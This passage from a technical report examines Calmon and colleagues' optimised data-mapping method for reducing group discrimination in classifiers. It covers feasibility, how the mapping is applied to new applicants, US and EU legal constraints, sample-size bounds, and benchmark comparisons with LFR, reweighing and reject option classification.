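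With 10,000 applicants in each group, the standard deviation falls to about 0.45 points. The altered data still exceed the tolerance in about half of all draws, but only slightly. A user who has to guarantee a certain ratio should therefore set ε a little lower than that ratio requires and check the altered data. On a small dataset, a very strict tolerance mostly adds expected distortion, and chance can undo the gain in fairness, as in AI Fairness 360's credit tutorial.

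### What infeasibility tells the user

Calmon and colleagues briefly mention in the December paper that the distortion limits may make the problem infeasible. According to their 2018 summary, their software checks for this before continuing. Because the problem is convex, a solver can prove that no mapping meets the constraints, rather than just failing to find one in the time allowed.

One reviewer disliked the prospect of relaxing the thresholds and trying again, and another asked for conditions under which a solution exists. When the cost of changing a label does not depend on the features, such a condition is easy to write down. Let p be the share of a group with label 1, k₁ the cost of removing that label and k₀ the cost of adding it. If c is no larger than either cost, the group's rate after the mapping can be anywhere from

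p(1 − c/k₁) to p + (1 − p)c/k₀.

The problem is feasible if a user can pick one rate from each group's range so that the rates together satisfy the group constraint. The user can check this by hand before running a solver, and can see which group causes any failure.

The user can also avoid repeated trial and error by fixing c and finding the smallest ε that any mapping can achieve. In the target form, this is a single linear program, because each constraint remains linear when ε is unknown. In the pairwise form, a computer can narrow down the value by repeatedly halving the interval. For the loan example with a budget of 0.1, the smallest ε is 0.54 / 0.37 − 1 = 0.46, so the bank can reduce the measure from 1 to 0.46 within that budget, but no further.

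The reviewer who raised the problem also wondered whether infeasibility reveals something about the dataset. It does show that the gap between groups is large relative to the label changes allowed, but the user chooses which changes to allow. In the defendants' data with c = 0.25, a tolerance of 0.2 was infeasible only because the penalties ruled out new "re-offended" labels. If adding a label had carried a penalty of 1, like removing one, all four groups could have had the same rate, anywhere between 44.5% and 52.5%. Calmon and colleagues had good reason to forbid adding these labels, so the infeasibility reflects their ethical judgement as much as the data.

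Users also cannot tell from infeasibility why the groups differ. In the university example, the problem has no solution when the tolerance on overall admission rates is 0.25 and the budget is below 0.08, although the same tolerance applied within departments requires no changes. Users should therefore examine the source of the gap before loosening any limits. If the labels reflect prejudiced decisions, a larger budget may be justified, but reviewing the doubtful cases individually would correct the records less arbitrarily than a random draw.

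## Applying the mapping to new people

When a bank has trained a model on altered loan records, new applicants' features have to match the data it learned from, so Calmon and colleagues alter them in the same way before the model makes a prediction. They cannot use the full table for this, because each row is for a particular label, and the label is what the bank wants to predict.

### Redrawing the features without a label

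Calmon and colleagues solve this by averaging over the unknown label. For each group and combination of features, they take the two rows that differ only in the original label and weight them by how common each label was among past people of that kind. They then add up the columns that differ only in the new label, which they no longer need. The result is the apply-time mapping:

p(x̂ | d, x) = Σ p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) × p(y | d, x), summed over y and ŷ.

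In the made-up loan table, the mapping moves a southerner from group B north with probability 0.05 if the bank refused them, and never if it approved them. The bank refused 70% of southerners from group B, so the mapping moves a new southerner from that group north with probability 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. All other new applicants keep their neighbourhood. The computer draws a neighbourhood for each applicant and passes it, with their group, to the model, which returns a probability of approval.

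Someone who applies twice could get two different results, because the draw is random. A bank can avoid this by scoring every possible replacement with the model and averaging the scores, weighted by the apply-time probabilities. This leaves each group's expected average score unchanged.

### The distortion limit for new people

The expected distortion for a person with label y is at most c(d, x, y). Averaging over the two possible labels gives

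E[δ | d, x] = Σ p(y | d, x) × E[δ | d, x, y] ≤ Σ p(y | d, x) × c(d, x, y), summed over y.

The limit does not change if both labels have the same budget, as with the defendants in the December 2017 version, whose budgets are 0.4 or 0.3 depending on race but not on the label. If a bank sets a budget of 0 for approved southerners in group B and 0.3 for refused ones, the limit for a new southerner from that group is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

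A budget of 0 for only one label therefore protects no one once the label is unknown. Under the loan table, an approved southerner in group B never moves, but a new southern applicant in that group who would have been approved has the same 3.5% chance of moving as any other southerner in the group. A user who wants to rule out a change to new people's features has to forbid it for both labels.

The limit also covers label changes, which don't occur at this stage. If δ is the sum of a penalty for changing the features and a penalty for changing the label, as in the loan example, the distortion of the features alone is lower, at 0.035 × 2 = 0.07 for the new southerner.

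### Why equal label rates carry over to predictions

Write ỹ for the model's prediction. Calmon and colleagues assume that the model reproduces the label rates in the altered data for each group and combination of features, so that p(ỹ | x̂, d) ≈ p(ŷ | x̂, d). If new people resemble the old ones, the apply-time mapping also gives each group the same mix of altered features as in the training data. Then

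p(ỹ | d) = Σ p(ỹ | x̂, d) × p(x̂ | d) ≈ Σ p(ŷ | x̂, d) × p(x̂ | d) = p(ŷ | d),

where the sums cover all values of x̂. Each group's predicted rate therefore matches its label rate in the altered data, which the group constraint already controls.

These are the approval rates that a model would learn from the altered loan data:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North | 36 of 80 (45.0%) | 8.8 of 22.8 (38.6%) |
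| South | 9 of 20 (45.0%) | 35.2 of 77.2 (45.6%) |

For 100 new applicants from each group, the average predicted chance is 45% in group A and 44% in group B, the same as in the altered labels.

The model can be wrong for some combinations of features, as long as its errors cancel out within each group. Logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, meets this condition on its training data if it includes a separate term for each group and does not penalise large weights. A penalty may shrink the group terms so that the errors no longer cancel out.

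### What a cut-off can do

The derivation concerns average probabilities, but a bank usually has to approve or reject each applicant. Suppose half the people in one group have a predicted chance of 0.8 and the other half 0.1, while everyone in a second group has a chance of 0.45. Both groups average 0.45. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, it approves half of the first group and nobody in the second.

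The gap can be even larger. If a group's average predicted chance is 0.45, the share of its members with a predicted chance of at least 0.5 can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Groups with equal averages can therefore receive very different decisions.

In the altered loan data, all four predicted rates are below 0.5, so a cut-off at 0.5 rejects everyone. Lowering it to 0.455 approves only the southerners in group B, who make up about 77% of that group, and nobody in group A. A bank could preserve parity by approving each applicant at random with the predicted probability, but few applicants would accept a lottery. It could also set a different cut-off for each group, which would require using group membership again. The bank should check the approval rates that its chosen rule produces.

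### Withholding the group from the model

If the model may not use D, it can learn only the pooled rate p(ŷ | x̂). A group's average prediction is then

p(ỹ | d) ≈ Σ p(ŷ | x̂) × p(x̂ | d),

which generally differs from p(ŷ | d). Groups with different features can get different predictions even if their altered labels have the same rate.

The loan mapping that leaves the overall distribution unchanged shows the problem. It brings the groups' approval rates to 47% and 43%, but a model that doesn't use D still predicts approval rates of 54% in the north and 36% in the south. After the apply-time mapping, 74% of group A and 26% of group B count as northerners, so the average predictions are 49.3% and 40.7%. Group A's rate is 1.21 times group B's, compared with 1.27 times with no mapping.

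#### The independence condition

Parity carries over if, among people with the same altered features, the group reveals nothing more about the altered label:

p(ŷ | x̂, d) = p(ŷ | x̂).

The pooled model then makes the same predictions as a model that uses D. To guarantee this, Calmon and colleagues would require the mapping to have the form

p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y) = p(ŷ | x̂) × p(x̂ | d, x, y).

The computer first redraws the features, then draws a label from the new features alone, using the same rule for everyone. The probabilities for both steps are unknown, and the constraint multiplies them together, so the problem is no longer convex.

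Two extreme tables show why. The first records everyone in group A as a northerner, everyone in group B as a southerner, and everyone as refused. The second swaps the neighbourhoods and records everyone as approved. Each table satisfies the condition because it gives everyone the same label. But if a coin toss determines which table applies to each record, all northerners from group A are refused and all northerners from group B are approved. This mixture violates the condition, although a convex problem would have to allow it.

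Calmon and colleagues propose two workarounds:

1. Fix the label rule at p(y | x), the original pooled rate for each combination of features, and optimise only the changes to the features. For total variation, KL divergence and related measures, no other label rule gives a lower objective for the same altered features. The bank can also train its model on the original data and keep using it. However, the constraints may become infeasible.
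2. Alternate between the two factors. With the label rule fixed, the problem is convex in the feature changes, and the reverse is also true. Each step leaves the objective the same or lowers it, but the process can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

Neither works in the loan example with a budget of 0.3. Suppose the rule approves northerners with probability r. An approved northerner who stays in the north then loses the approval with probability 1 − r, and a refused one gains an approval with probability r. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, and moving an applicant uses even more of the budget than changing the label, so no budget below 0.5 is enough.

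The condition on p(ŷ | x̂, d) is less strict than the one Calmon and colleagues impose, because it lets the new label depend on the old one. It also becomes linear if the user fixes p(ŷ | x̂) in advance. In the loan example, the user could set an approval rate of 45% for both neighbourhoods. The mapping would then change a quarter of group A's approvals to refusals and 3 in 14 of group B's refusals to approvals, which is within the budget. The total variation would be 0.09, but neighbourhood would no longer help to predict the new label.

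This version also means the bank does not need to know a new applicant's group, because the features never change. Normally, the decision still depends on D even when the model is not given it, because the mapping applied to new applicants depends on their group.

### The law on using group membership

Calmon and colleagues concede that using D in a model may count as disparate treatment, but argue that its purpose and effect are to reduce disparate impact. They compare it to the "fair affirmative action" that Dwork and colleagues proposed.

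#### United States

American law leaves little room for this argument. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Applying a mapping that improves the features of one race's applicants comes close to such an adjustment.

In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Regulation B, which implements the act, also generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. Many lenders would therefore lack the data required to use the mapping for new applicants. The rules on age are looser. A creditor may consider an applicant's age if it does so fairly, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) point out in *To Split or Not to Split*.

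Until 2026, lenders could cite the risk of disparate-impact claims as a reason to correct their models. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not allow such claims. The rule also prohibits or restricts targeting special purpose credit programs by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to the law firm Steptoe's memo *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Regulation B had referred to disparate impact since 1977, as the consumer group NCLC notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The rule took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the courts will agree with it.

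Employers face a similar change. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require only that they be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is also heading to the Supreme Court and may affect employment law.

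Criminal courts have accepted some uses of group membership. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take gender into account because this made its scores more accurate. The Constitution, however, subjects racial classifications by the state to the strictest review.

#### European Union

In the EU, a developer first needs a legal basis for holding the data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not gender or age. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools. These providers may process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.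 They must protect the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

The exception suits the training stage of the method better than its use on new people. A developer could use records of ethnic origin to compute the table and alter the training data, then delete those records. Applying the mapping to new people, however, requires the ethnic origin of every applicant for as long as the system is in use. Article 22 of the GDPR also forbids using special categories of data to make fully automated decisions with significant effects, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

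Permission to process the data does not make unequal treatment lawful either. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination based on ethnic origin in employment and services, but allows limited positive action. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers use risk statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

In both jurisdictions, using a mapping that changes only the training labels, with a model that ignores D, carries less legal risk than using the full method. Some risk remains because the mapping still treats past records differently by group.

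### When a classifier gains from knowing the group

Calmon's research group at Harvard later studied how much worse a model performs if it may not use D. Wang and colleagues compare a single model that ignores the group with separate models for each group. Their measure, the benefit-of-splitting, is how much the separate models reduce the larger of the two groups' errors. With unlimited data and no restriction on the type of model, separate models never do worse.

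They proved that separate models for each group help most when the groups have similar features but different relationships between features and labels. In the original loan data, the approval rate is 60% for group A and 30% for group B in both neighbourhoods. If the two groups also lived in the same places, the best model without D would predict 45% for everyone and be 15 points off for each group. But neighbourhood partly reveals the group, so a model can predict 60% in the north and 30% in the south and be only 6 points off on average for each group. Separate models would then gain 6 points instead of 15.

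Error here is measured against the officers' approval rates, so separate models would be more accurate only because they reproduce the officers' discrimination exactly. Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with fields such as medicine, where an accurate prediction benefits the patient. In the altered loan data, the groups' rates differ by 6.4 points in the north and 0.6 points in the south, so there is much less to gain from using D.

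The type of model matters too. If the groups' features barely overlap and each group follows a different rule, a flexible model without D can apply the right rule to each region of the data, while a simple one may fail for one of the groups. When data is limited, separate models for each group can also do worse than a single model, because the smaller group may have too few records to learn from.

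Wang and colleagues tested the theory on 40 public datasets with at least 8,000 records per group, treating the first yes-or-no feature as the protected attribute. Splitting brought little benefit where the best models for the two groups were similar. It helped considerably in the two datasets where the best models differed but the features were similar. The theory makes no prediction for datasets in which both the models and the features differed, and the results for those datasets varied.

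Another study by the group shows that a model's average error can fall while its error for some people rises. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression on the Adult data with and without sex, race and immigration status. On separate test data, adding the three attributes lowered the overall error from 19.5% to 19.3%, but raised it from 21.6% to 24.4% for non-white male residents. This model only added a term for each attribute, whereas Wang and colleagues' result for unlimited data concerns fully separate models.

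It can also be impossible to check reliably whether every group benefits. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that no test can do this for a model with 19 or more yes-or-no group attributes, even with data on all 8 billion people in the world. Nineteen such attributes define 524,288 groups, each with about 15,000 people on average. As a rule of thumb, the researchers recommend having more samples per group than there are groups.

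### How many records the guarantees need

The optimisation treats the label rates and feature frequencies in the sample as if they were exact. Calmon and colleagues therefore ask how far the guarantees can slip when the mapping meets the true population. Let n be the number of records. According to their April preprint, with probability 1 − β, the group difference exceeds ε, and the change to the overall distribution exceeds its value in the sample, by at most an amount of order

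√((1/n) × log(n/β)).

A reviewer of Calmon and colleagues' paper objected that this notation hides the most important quantity, the number m of possible combinations of group, features and label. The reviewer gave the correct order as

√((m/n) × log(1 + n/m) + (1/n) × log(1/β)).

Each additional yes-or-no variable at least doubles m, so the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The reviewer concluded that the method is not learnable in this sense. The preprint does mention that the hidden constants depend on the number of combinations and on the probability of the rarest one. The published version states explicitly that convergence depends on m, and Calmon and colleagues recommend reducing the number of dimensions when m is large.

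#### The bound for the defendants' data

The proof contains an explicit bound. It first limits the KL divergence between the sample and the true population. With probability at least 1 − β, this divergence is below

τ = (1/n) × ln[(1/β) × (e(n + m)/m)^m].

Applying the same mapping to both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. Pinsker's inequality then converts τ into a limit on the sum of absolute differences. The proof uses this limit twice, once for the original data and once for the altered data, which gives a total slack of 4√(2τ).

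The December experiments on the defendants' data trained on about 5,770 records at a time. With two races, 18 combinations of features and two labels, m is 72. At 95% confidence, τ is 0.068 and the slack is about 1.5. The sum of absolute differences cannot exceed 2, so the guarantee rules out very little. The proof uses a constant in Pinsker's inequality that is twice as large as necessary. The standard constant reduces the slack to 0.74, which is still far too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 580,000 records, or about 33 million for a dataset with two groups and ten yes-or-no features.

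The guarantee for label rates does not apply to these data. Its proof requires τ to be small, and with two groups and two labels the limit on τ is at most 0.0185. The limit is that high only if the groups are equally large and have label rates of 50%. Even then, m = 72 would require about 27,000 records.

These bounds are very pessimistic because they must hold for every possible mapping and population. For the same n and m, the average slack in the overall distribution is at most about 0.19 by direct calculation. The error in label rates is usually smaller. For a mapping fixed in advance, the label rate in a group of 2,000 people has a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points. An error of that size still matters when ε is 0.05, because a 5% tolerance on a rate of 40% is only 2 points. A user can learn more from testing the mapping and the model on records held back from training than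 from the theoretical bound.

Another reviewer pointed out that the result does not cover how a wrong estimate of the population affects individual fairness. This matters only for new people, because their weights p(y | d, x) come from the sample, so the probabilities used to transform their data can be wrong. But if both labels have the same budget, the limit on changes to the features holds whatever the weights are.

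### Different populations and unseen combinations

The sample-size result assumes that new people come from the same population as the training data. The population may change, but with a fixed mapping and model, each group's average prediction depends only on the mix of features within that group. If group B's share of applicants doubles, the average for each group stays the same. A change in how features relate to creditworthiness does not affect these averages either, but it makes the predictions less accurate.

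But a change in a group's features can break parity. Suppose all new applicants from group B live in the north. The model that uses D gives them an average approval chance of 38.6%, compared with 45% for group A. The ratio is 1.17, which differs from 1 by more than the tolerance of 0.1. The bank would have to notice the change, estimate the new frequencies and solve the problem again.

If a combination of group, features and label never occurs in the training data, its row in the table affects neither the objective nor the label rates, so the solver can fill it with any probabilities that respect the distortion limit. If a combination of group and features never occurs with any label, the weights p(y | d, x) are undefined, and so is the apply-time mapping. A sensible rule is to leave such a person's features unchanged, which causes no distortion. The model's prediction is still a guess, because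 it has never been trained on anyone from that group with those features.

Combinations with only a few records are almost as unreliable. If the sample contains only two people with a given combination and the bank refused both, the apply-time mapping is computed as if the bank would refuse everyone like them. Calmon and colleagues note that with too few records it is hard to verify discrimination against such people, so controlling it may not be meaningful. They suggest merging similar combinations, for example by clustering, which gives each remaining combination more records but loses some detail.

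## Experimental results with trained classifiers

The group constraint applies to the labels in the altered data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardised descriptions of bias-mitigation methods, lists the method's fairness guarantee as covering the dataset, not a model's output. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how equally a trained model treats the groups and how much accuracy it loses.

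### The 2017 experiment

In the December 2017 version, Calmon and colleagues tested the method on two datasets.

| | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 7,214 | 32,561 |
| Protected attribute | Race | Gender |
| Features | Severity of charge, prior offences, age band | Age in decades, education in years |
| Label 1 | Re-offended | High income |

Calmon and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the records into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. In each round, they computed the mapping from the training records alone, once with ε = 0.05 and once with ε = 0.1. They then fitted two kinds of model to the altered records, a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Before testing, they redrew the test set's features with the apply-time mapping. They compared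 the predictions with the original labels.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the untouched data and on data without the protected attribute, and they also ran LFR.

Calmon and colleagues measured discrimination with the same ratio as in the group constraint, applied to each group's average prediction for label 1. They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with label 1 than to a randomly chosen person with label 0. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

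The two datasets start from very different levels of inequality. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, give re-offending rates of 51% for African-American defendants and 39% for others in COMPAS, and high-income rates of 32% for men and 11% for women in Adult. The ratio measure is therefore about 0.3 for COMPAS and 1.9 for Adult. Reducing it to 0.1 means removing two thirds of the discrimination in COMPAS, but about 95% in Adult.

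### How LFR works

LFR replaces each person's features with a set of weights that express how closely the person resembles a few prototypes. The prototypes are invented people whose features the algorithm chooses during training. If d(x, v_k) is the distance between person x and prototype k, the person's weight on that prototype is

M_k(x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)).

Someone at a distance of 1 from one prototype and 2 from another has weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Each prototype has a prediction between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the weighted average of these. If the two prototypes have predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the person's prediction is 0.64.

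The algorithm looks for prototypes and predictions that minimise

A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.

- L_z is the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' average weights.
- L_x is the error made when reconstructing the original features from the weights.
- L_y is the error in predicting the label.

The user chooses the three coefficients A_z, A_x and A_y. If L_z is 0, both groups have the same average weights and therefore the same average prediction. Otherwise, the two average predictions differ by at most half of L_z.

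LFR combines all its aims in one sum, so a gain on one can offset a loss on another. A user cannot tell in advance how large a gap between groups a given A_z will leave, whereas ε directly limits the gap. The LFR problem is also not convex, so the result can depend on where the search starts. Calmon and colleagues add that LFR measures individual change by the features alone, ignoring the label, and that its notion of utility depends on one particular classifier.

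LFR allows only two groups, so the main experiments use a binary protected attribute. Calmon and colleagues found no available code for LFR and wrote their own version. They set A_z to 50, A_x to 0.01 and A_y to 1, as Zemel and colleagues had recommended, and report that reasonable changes to these values made no significant difference.

### Where LFR did better

On COMPAS, both kinds of model reproduced the discrimination in the untouched data. Dropping race removed only part of it. Training on the altered data brought discrimination close to the chosen ε but lowered AUC. LFR also reduced discrimination below the level reached by dropping race, and it lowered AUC less than the mapping did.

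Calmon and colleagues suggest that LFR did better because it can search freely among representations. Their own method has to keep the original variables and respect the distortion limits.

On Adult, the mapping again reduced discrimination towards ε with some loss of AUC, and this time LFR reduced it only slightly. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. LFR limits the difference between the groups' average predictions, but their ratio can still be high when both averages are low. Calmon and colleagues make this point and say their result therefore does not contradict the better one Zemel and colleagues had published. They also used fewer records and 31 binary features, compared with 103 in the earlier study.

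With other coefficients, LFR could also reach low discrimination on Adult, but its AUC then fell below the range of the published plot. Calmon and colleagues call their method competitive with LFR but do not claim that it outperforms LFR, because each method can reach different combinations of discrimination and AUC. They describe the direct control of discrimination through one parameter as an advantage of their method.

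### The reviewers' objections

The conference reviewers of the paper by Calmon and colleagues were not convinced by its comparison with LFR. One called it unfair because LFR's coefficients needed proper tuning. Another thought it was probably fair, since nobody had tuned either method, but uninformative for the same reason. A third thought LFR had both a higher AUC and less discrimination on COMPAS, and doubted the results showed that the new method was even comparable. Reviewers also asked for more values of ε, more datasets, running times, and comparisons with methods that change the learning algorithm or the predictions.

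These objections are largely justified. Two values of ε are enough to show that the parameter works, but too few to draw a curve to compare with LFR's. To show which method is better, Calmon and colleagues would have had to tune LFR to the same level of discrimination and compare the AUCs.

One reviewer also questioned whether the method was practical, because the loss in AUC was much larger than the difference between logistic regression and a random forest. This comparison is too strict for COMPAS. With two races and 18 combinations of features, a model can distinguish only 36 kinds of defendant, so a random forest can improve little on logistic regression.

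Some loss of AUC is unavoidable in this design. The mapping applied at test time randomly replaces some people's features, which adds noise to their scores. Equalising the groups' scores also removes information that helps to predict the original labels, because the groups differ in those labels. Averaging the scores over all possible replacements would reduce the noise but would not restore that information.

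### An independent test of accuracy and parity

Islam and colleagues compared 13 approaches to fair classification, including this one, and tested 18 variants in their main comparison. They took the code for the mapping from AIF360 and trained a logistic regression on the altered data. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with sex as the protected attribute.

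The table shows averages over five-fold cross-validation for the mapping and two simpler methods, resampling and reject option classification. Resampling is the technique of Kamiran and Calders. Reject option classification adjusts a trained model's predictions for people close to the cut-off, giving favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. The ratio is the lower of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions divided by the higher, so 1 means parity.

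| Data | Method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 84% | 0.27 |
| | Optimised mapping | 75% | 0.89 |
| | Resampling | 77% | 0.79 |
| | Reject option | 76% | 0.95 |
| COMPAS | None | 68% | 0.57 |
| | Optimised mapping | 64% | 0.78 |
| | Resampling | 61% | 0.94 |
| | Reject option | 60% | 0.93 |
| German credit | None | 77% | 0.82 |
| | Optimised mapping | 76% | 0.99 |
| | Resampling | 72% | 0.96 |
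| | Reject option | 67% | 0.95 |

The mapping made predictions more equal on all three datasets, though on COMPAS it fell just short of the 80% rule. The loss of accuracy ranged from one percentage point on German credit to nine on Adult.

A model trained on the altered Adult data was only as accurate as a rule that predicts a low income for everyone, which is right for about 75% of the people in the data. However, the model identified 49% of the high earners, while the rule identifies none. Plain logistic regression identified 56%, and a model trained after resampling identified 21%.

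Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among high earners and among low earners, is a better measure for such uneven data. Calculated from the published precision and recall, it is roughly 66% for the mapping, 74% with no correction, 59% for resampling and 77% for the reject option. On Adult, the mapping beats resampling in both balanced accuracy and parity, but the reject option beats the mapping on both.

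Part of the loss on Adult may come from grouping values into categories. The AIF360 code requires this, whereas a plain logistic regression can use exact ages and working hours. A fairer test would compare the mapping with a model trained on the same coarse features.

The mapping also narrowed the gaps in error rates on all three datasets, although it is not designed to. Among COMPAS defendants who re-offended, the plain model correctly identified members of one racial group 25 percentage points more often than members of the other. The mapping reduced this gap to 17 points.

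### Evidence on the treatment of individuals

One reviewer had asked Calmon and colleagues to compare their method with LFR on individual fairness. Islam and colleagues provide some evidence on individual fairness, though not for LFR. They measured the share of people whose prediction would change if only their protected attribute were different. With no correction, this share was 7% on Adult, 10% on COMPAS and 14% on German credit. With the mapping, it was 0%, 2% and 0%. Resampling raised it to 26% on COMPAS.

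This is a narrow test, which a method can pass just by withholding the protected attribute from the model, as several methods in the comparison do. Islam and colleagues themselves consider the measure too rigid, because it compares only people who are otherwise identical, not those who are merely similar.

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, measured consistency, which is higher the more a person's label agrees with the labels of people with similar features. The mapping changed consistency only slightly. It fell from 0.719 to 0.700 on Adult and from 0.661 to 0.644 on German credit, and rose from 0.595 to 0.610 on COMPAS. On this measure, redrawing labels at random does little harm, but the mapping does not make the treatment of similar people noticeably more even.

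LFR had a perfect consistency of 1 on all three datasets, but this score is misleading. LFR gave all 1,000 German applicants good credit and left only 161 of 5,278 COMPAS defendants with the favourable label, compared with 2,795 in the original data. If nearly everyone has the same label, people with similar features will have matching labels too. LFR would have ranked first in a comparison on consistency alone, so meeting the reviewer's request requires a measure that also penalises loss of information.

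None of these tests measures how much a person's replacement record differs from the original, the difference that the distortion budget limits. A user can calculate this directly from the table of probabilities.

### Running time

Islam and colleagues measured how much time each approach adds to training a plain logistic regression. They used one core of an ordinary laptop processor and varied the Adult data from 100 to 31,000 records and from two to ten attributes.

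The mapping was among the slower methods, and it reportedly scaled very poorly with the number of attributes. For several methods that alter data, running time seemed to grow exponentially with the number of attributes. The number of records had less effect, as expected, because adding records does not enlarge the table of probabilities as adding attributes does.

Resampling and a method by Michael Feldman and colleagues that edits each feature separately were about as fast as, or faster than, methods that only adjust predictions. Anyone whose dataset has many features would have to select or merge them before using the optimised mapping, and how they do this may affect accuracy more than the choice of ε.

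### Faulty data and different models

To test robustness, Islam and colleagues deliberately damaged the COMPAS training data in three ways:

- They swapped the values for age and prior convictions.
- They rescaled prior convictions and added noise to age.
- They deleted some values for race and re-offending and had standard software fill them in.

Each kind of error affected half of the African-American defendants but only a tenth of the others. This imitates real records, which are often worse for disadvantaged groups.

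Accuracy fell by 5 to 10% for most methods that alter the data or the learning algorithm. The optimised mapping also lost accuracy, but it maintained parity better than almost any other method. Islam and colleagues suggest that methods designed for parity perform well because they push the groups towards a fixed balance of outcomes, regardless of errors in the data. Methods that equalise error rates, which depend on correct labels, did much worse.

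Stable parity provides only limited reassurance here, because the model can select equal shares of each group and still select the wrong people if age and prior convictions are in the wrong columns.

The results also depend on the kind of model. Islam and colleagues tested the methods on Adult with five kinds: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, nearest neighbours and a neural network. The balance between accuracy and fairness varied considerably between models when the methods changed the data, but hardly at all when they adjusted predictions. A bank that publishes an altered dataset therefore cannot promise that every model trained on it will be equally fair.

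Most methods gave similar results across different random splits of the data, and about 1,000 training records were usually enough for stable results. These findings come from the Adult dataset, with few attributes, and far more data is still needed when there are many combinations of features.

### Comparison with simpler changes to the data

Several benchmarks suggest that reweighing, which changes no record at all, does as well as the optimised mapping or better. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods with seven kinds of model on up to eight prediction tasks, and repeated each run 50 times. These are the average ranks of four of the methods, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

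| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of predictions with labels | Statistical parity | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mapping | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| LFR | 14 | 16 | 2 | 15 |
| Reweighing | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Reject option (parity version) | 11 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Reweighing ranks above the optimised mapping in every column. LFR ranks near the top for parity but near the bottom for accuracy, which again suggests that it often achieves parity by discarding information. Chen and colleagues could run the optimised mapping on only six of the eight tasks because AIF360 does not support it for the other two datasets. The mapping's averages therefore cover fewer cases.

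The mapping ranked in the middle of the methods compared, but it was one of only seven that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the cases.

Chen and colleagues also compared each method with the crude alternative of replacing a random share of a model's predictions with the most common label. This makes the groups' outcomes more similar because it makes everyone's predictions equally uninformative. Reweighing beat this alternative, or improved both fairness and accuracy, in 77% of cases, more than any other method.

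In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) report results more favourable to the mapping. They introduced the toolkit of that name and tested its nine methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets, using 25 random splits of each. They set each model's cut-off to maximise balanced accuracy, which avoids the problem of a fixed cut-off at one half. On Adult, with race as the protected attribute, both reweighing and the optimised mapping made predictions considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Results on COMPAS were more mixed, and those on German credit varied widely between splits because the dataset is small.

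Two of the mapping's inventors, Ramamurthy and Varshney, also helped develop the toolkit, so this test is not independent. The results also do not show that the mapping is better than reweighing. For COMPAS, Bellamy and colleagues name reweighing and the reject option as good choices, but not the mapping.

The comparison by Oldfield and colleagues from 2025 points the same way for the altered data themselves. The ratio between the groups' rates of favourable labels changed as follows:

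| | Adult | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.360 | 0.788 | 0.897 |
| Optimised mapping | 0.816 | 0.906 | 0.927 |
| Reweighing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LFR | 0.601 | 0.786 | 1.000 |

Reweighing produces exact parity by construction, but Oldfield and colleagues judge that the mapping strikes a good balance because it reduced the gaps while keeping the overall number of favourable labels close to the original. On Adult, the remaining gap is much larger than the tolerances of 0.05 and 0.1 in the 2017 experiment would allow, so a stricter setting could probably have reduced it further. Oldfield and colleagues' published results for trained models cover only reweighing on Adult.

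Reweighing works only with learning algorithms that accept weights, and anyone who ignores the weights will still see the original pattern in the records. Unlike reweighing, the mapping lets an organisation release an altered dataset or set explicit limits on each change. But if the aim is only to train a fairer model, these benchmarks give little reason to do the extra work of defining a distortion function.

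### Adjusting predictions instead of data

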